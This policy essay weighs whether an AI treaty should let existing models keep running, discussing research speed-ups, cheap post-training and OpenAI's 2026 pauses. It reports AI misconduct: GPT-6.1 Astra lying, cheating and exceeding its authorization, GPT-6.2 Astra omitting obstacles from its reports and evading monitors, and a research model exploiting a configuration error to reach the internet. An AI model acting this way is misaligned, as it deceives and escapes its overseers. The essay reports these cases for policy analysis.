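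None of this suggests that DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.1-405B could do what Astra can. OpenAI first treated one of its models as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and people have used V3 and Llama since 2024 without any known catastrophe. The claim that running a model can't cause a catastrophe still seems likely to be true for models of that generation.

### Do existing models speed up the creation of stronger ones?

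AI companies now use existing models in several stages of making new ones. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Astra was the first model for which OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising training. OpenAI also had teams of AI agents attack its research systems while training was stopped in September, and it fixed the flaws they found before resuming.

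In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first publicly available model at the High level for AI self-improvement. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes this finding from the accompanying safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Under the 2025 framework, High means that the model helps about as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI does not place GPT-6.2 Astra at the far more demanding Critical level. One way to reach that level is to make a whole generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months.

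Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure is uncertain. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, however, the company found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

These two findings are compatible. If models do a share p of the work k times as fast as people did, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

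1 / (1 − p + p/k).

With p at 0.26, the whole would be only 1.35 times as fast even if Claude did its work instantly (an infinitely large k). This is a simplification, because it treats the 26% as a share of working time and ignores the help Claude surely also gives with work that people lead. But it shows why models can do a quarter of the work without doubling the speed.

Under a treaty, the main danger from faster research would be better algorithms. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. At the slowest rate, a developer could reach it with 10^24 FLOP after about 4.2 years, or 3.1 years if existing models made research 1.35 times as fast. At the fastest rate, it would take little more than a year even without help from existing models.

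A treaty could ban such research, as the MIRI draft does, but a ban is easier to enforce while the work depends on fairly few skilled people. Inspectors can interview researchers and notice when they disappear into a secret programme. Barnett expects these methods to be far less effective once AI systems can do the research themselves. So the claim that running existing models doesn't greatly speed up AI development may still be true, but the companies' own figures suggest it is becoming less so.

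### How much better can an old model get without a large training run?

Small amounts of post-training can produce large gains, at least on problems with answers that are easy to check. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained an existing Qwen model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 worked examples, which took 26 minutes on sixteen H100s. The training raised the model's score on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, from 8 of 30 problems to 15. The score rose to 17 when the researchers made the model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop.

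Even at the chips' full rated speed, 26 minutes of training uses only about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, one four-hundredth of what the MIRI draft would let anyone use without permission. But the examples came from a stronger Google model, so part of the gain depended on Google's large training run.

DeepSeek reported that its R1-Zero model, an experimental forerunner of R1, solved an average of 71% of the same contest's problems with one attempt at each, and 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers. OpenAI reported that its o4-mini model scored 92.7% on the following year's contest, and 99.5% when it could run short Python programs.

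| Change | Before | After | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a Qwen model on 1,000 examples | 27% | 50% | At most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP |
| Making the same model reason for longer | 50% | 57% | Longer answers |
| Taking R1-Zero's most common answer | 71% | 87% | 64 attempts instead of one |
| Letting o4-mini run programs | 93% | 99.5% | Short programs |

Companies now sell some of these methods as settings. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol with a "max" reasoning effort setting, which gives the model the most time to reason, and an "ultra" mode, which divides complex work among several subagents.

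Barnett is less worried about longer inference if dangerous amounts of it would need large clusters, because a treaty would already monitor those. This is a fair point about extreme cases, but small clusters can still run a lot of inference. At the 21,000 tokens a second estimated earlier for V3 on sixteen H100s, 64 attempts of 20,000 tokens each would take about a minute, and generating a billion tokens for one problem would take about 13 hours.

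Still, better results in a mathematics contest don't show that someone could make a 2024 model as capable as Astra. AI companies are spending billions of dollars on large training runs, which they would have little reason to do if a few hours on sixteen chips gave the same result. The claim that old models can't improve much without large training runs is false for some narrow abilities, but there is no good evidence yet that methods that use little compute can make old models match the most capable ones. Old models will presumably improve further as these methods get better.

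### OpenAI restricted models that it had already trained

OpenAI's response to the July incident restricted running models as well as training them. The company reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each type of work separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

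From 7 August, OpenAI required monitoring whenever anyone inside the company ran Astra with tools, and it later added monitoring for customers' use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute being monitored, so an operator running models on 10,000 H100s would need about 2,000 more to monitor them. That is expensive but clearly affordable for a large company.

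In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training for its most capable models, along with evaluation and "inference with tool-use". The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference" on 1 October.

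OpenAI stopped its own researchers from running the models in certain ways, but apparently not its customers, and work on customer products continued during the August pause. The pauses are therefore not an example of a company withdrawing an existing product because running it was too dangerous. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI gives a sensible reason for treating the two groups differently. Models in development may not have finished their safety training, and researchers deliberately test them in dangerous ways.

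OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to what a treaty might require. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

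OpenAI says it held GPT-6.1 Astra back, which implies that it still has the weights. If a treaty exempted every model trained before it took effect, OpenAI could keep the model, run it internally and release it later, even though OpenAI had judged it unready.

OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. OpenAI says it does about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but is more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It is also better at evading monitors in some tests. thezvi doubts that OpenAI's precautions would be enough when the stakes are highest. The delay lasted less than two months, and afterwards there was another existing model, more capable than the last.

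The AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reviewed some of OpenAI's controls and in October reported several weaknesses in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

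OpenAI has since made its checks more formal. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes one safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and another before it reaches the public. OpenAI had already argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That requirement would not affect a model that nobody was training further.

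### The benefits of continued use

Existing models do useful work, including some that makes other AI systems less dangerous. OpenAI's agents were testing the company's defences when they found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites and programs use. Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on affected systems. OpenAI reported it, and Brotli's maintainers released corrected versions.

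Limiting a model's abilities can therefore weaken security as well as cost money. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would stop agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to fix their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI's monitors may also interrupt long tasks that have little to do with cybersecurity. A treaty that withdrew Astra altogether would take it from all these defenders, while a government that cheated might secretly keep a copy for attacks.

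This is the best argument for keeping even the newest models in use, but it supports supervised use rather than a complete exemption. OpenAI already gives selected testers more access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities than ordinary customers get. A treaty could allow the same arrangement in monitored data centres while banning publication of the weights.

### How costly would withdrawal be?

AI companies regularly withdraw old models for commercial reasons. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove its o3 model from ChatGPT on 26 August, giving users 90 days' notice. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page also lists dates after which programmers can no longer use certain models in their own software. So customers can cope with losing a particular model if they have time to prepare.

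But they usually move to a better model, and a treaty would make them move to a worse one. A company that had built a product around Astra's ability to work alone for long periods might find that no older model could do the job. This would still be much less disruptive than withdrawing every model above 10^24 FLOP, because most people could go back to the models they used a few months earlier.

Barnett expects businesses, armed forces and individuals to become more dependent on AI. This strengthens the political case for letting people keep existing models. But if negotiations take years, letting them do so would work against the treaty's purpose, because each new generation of models would be more dangerous and harder to give up.

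### An earlier cut-off date or a capability test

Drafters could exempt old models but not the newest ones by setting a cut-off date in the past, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does. With a cut-off of 1 January 2026, for example, people could keep using GPT-4, Grok-3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B, but GPT-6 Astra would need permission. The rule would be easy to apply to well-known models because their release dates are public.

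A cutoff date is a rough guide to danger, however. It would restrict a harmless small model from 2026 and exempt an old model that someone had greatly improved since. It could also cause a dispute between governments, since the United States might have to restrict closed models such as Astra while China's older open-weight models stayed in use everywhere. A company that expected its newest model to be restricted might publish the weights before the treaty took effect, so governments would need to ban such releases while they negotiated.

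A capability test would match restrictions more closely to the danger a model poses. The treaty could exempt existing models by default but require controls on any that reached a level like OpenAI's Critical threshold. OpenAI's framework already bases controls on capability, but only for the company's own models.

Test results depend on the tools, time and level of access that the testers allow. OpenAI's published cyber results for Astra, for instance, come from a version with fewer restrictions than ordinary customers get. A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. Barnett warns that nobody knows how to measure whether a model could set off catastrophically dangerous AI development, and that governments might recognise the threshold only after passing it.

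Governments could combine the two methods by using the cut-off date to set the burden of proof. A model from before the cut-off would stay in use unless tests showed it to be dangerous, while a newer model would stay under supervision until tests gave good evidence that it was safe. Mistaken test results would then do less damage for the newest models, where mistakes are most likely to be serious. If an older open-weight model failed its tests, governments could close only the large public services that run it.
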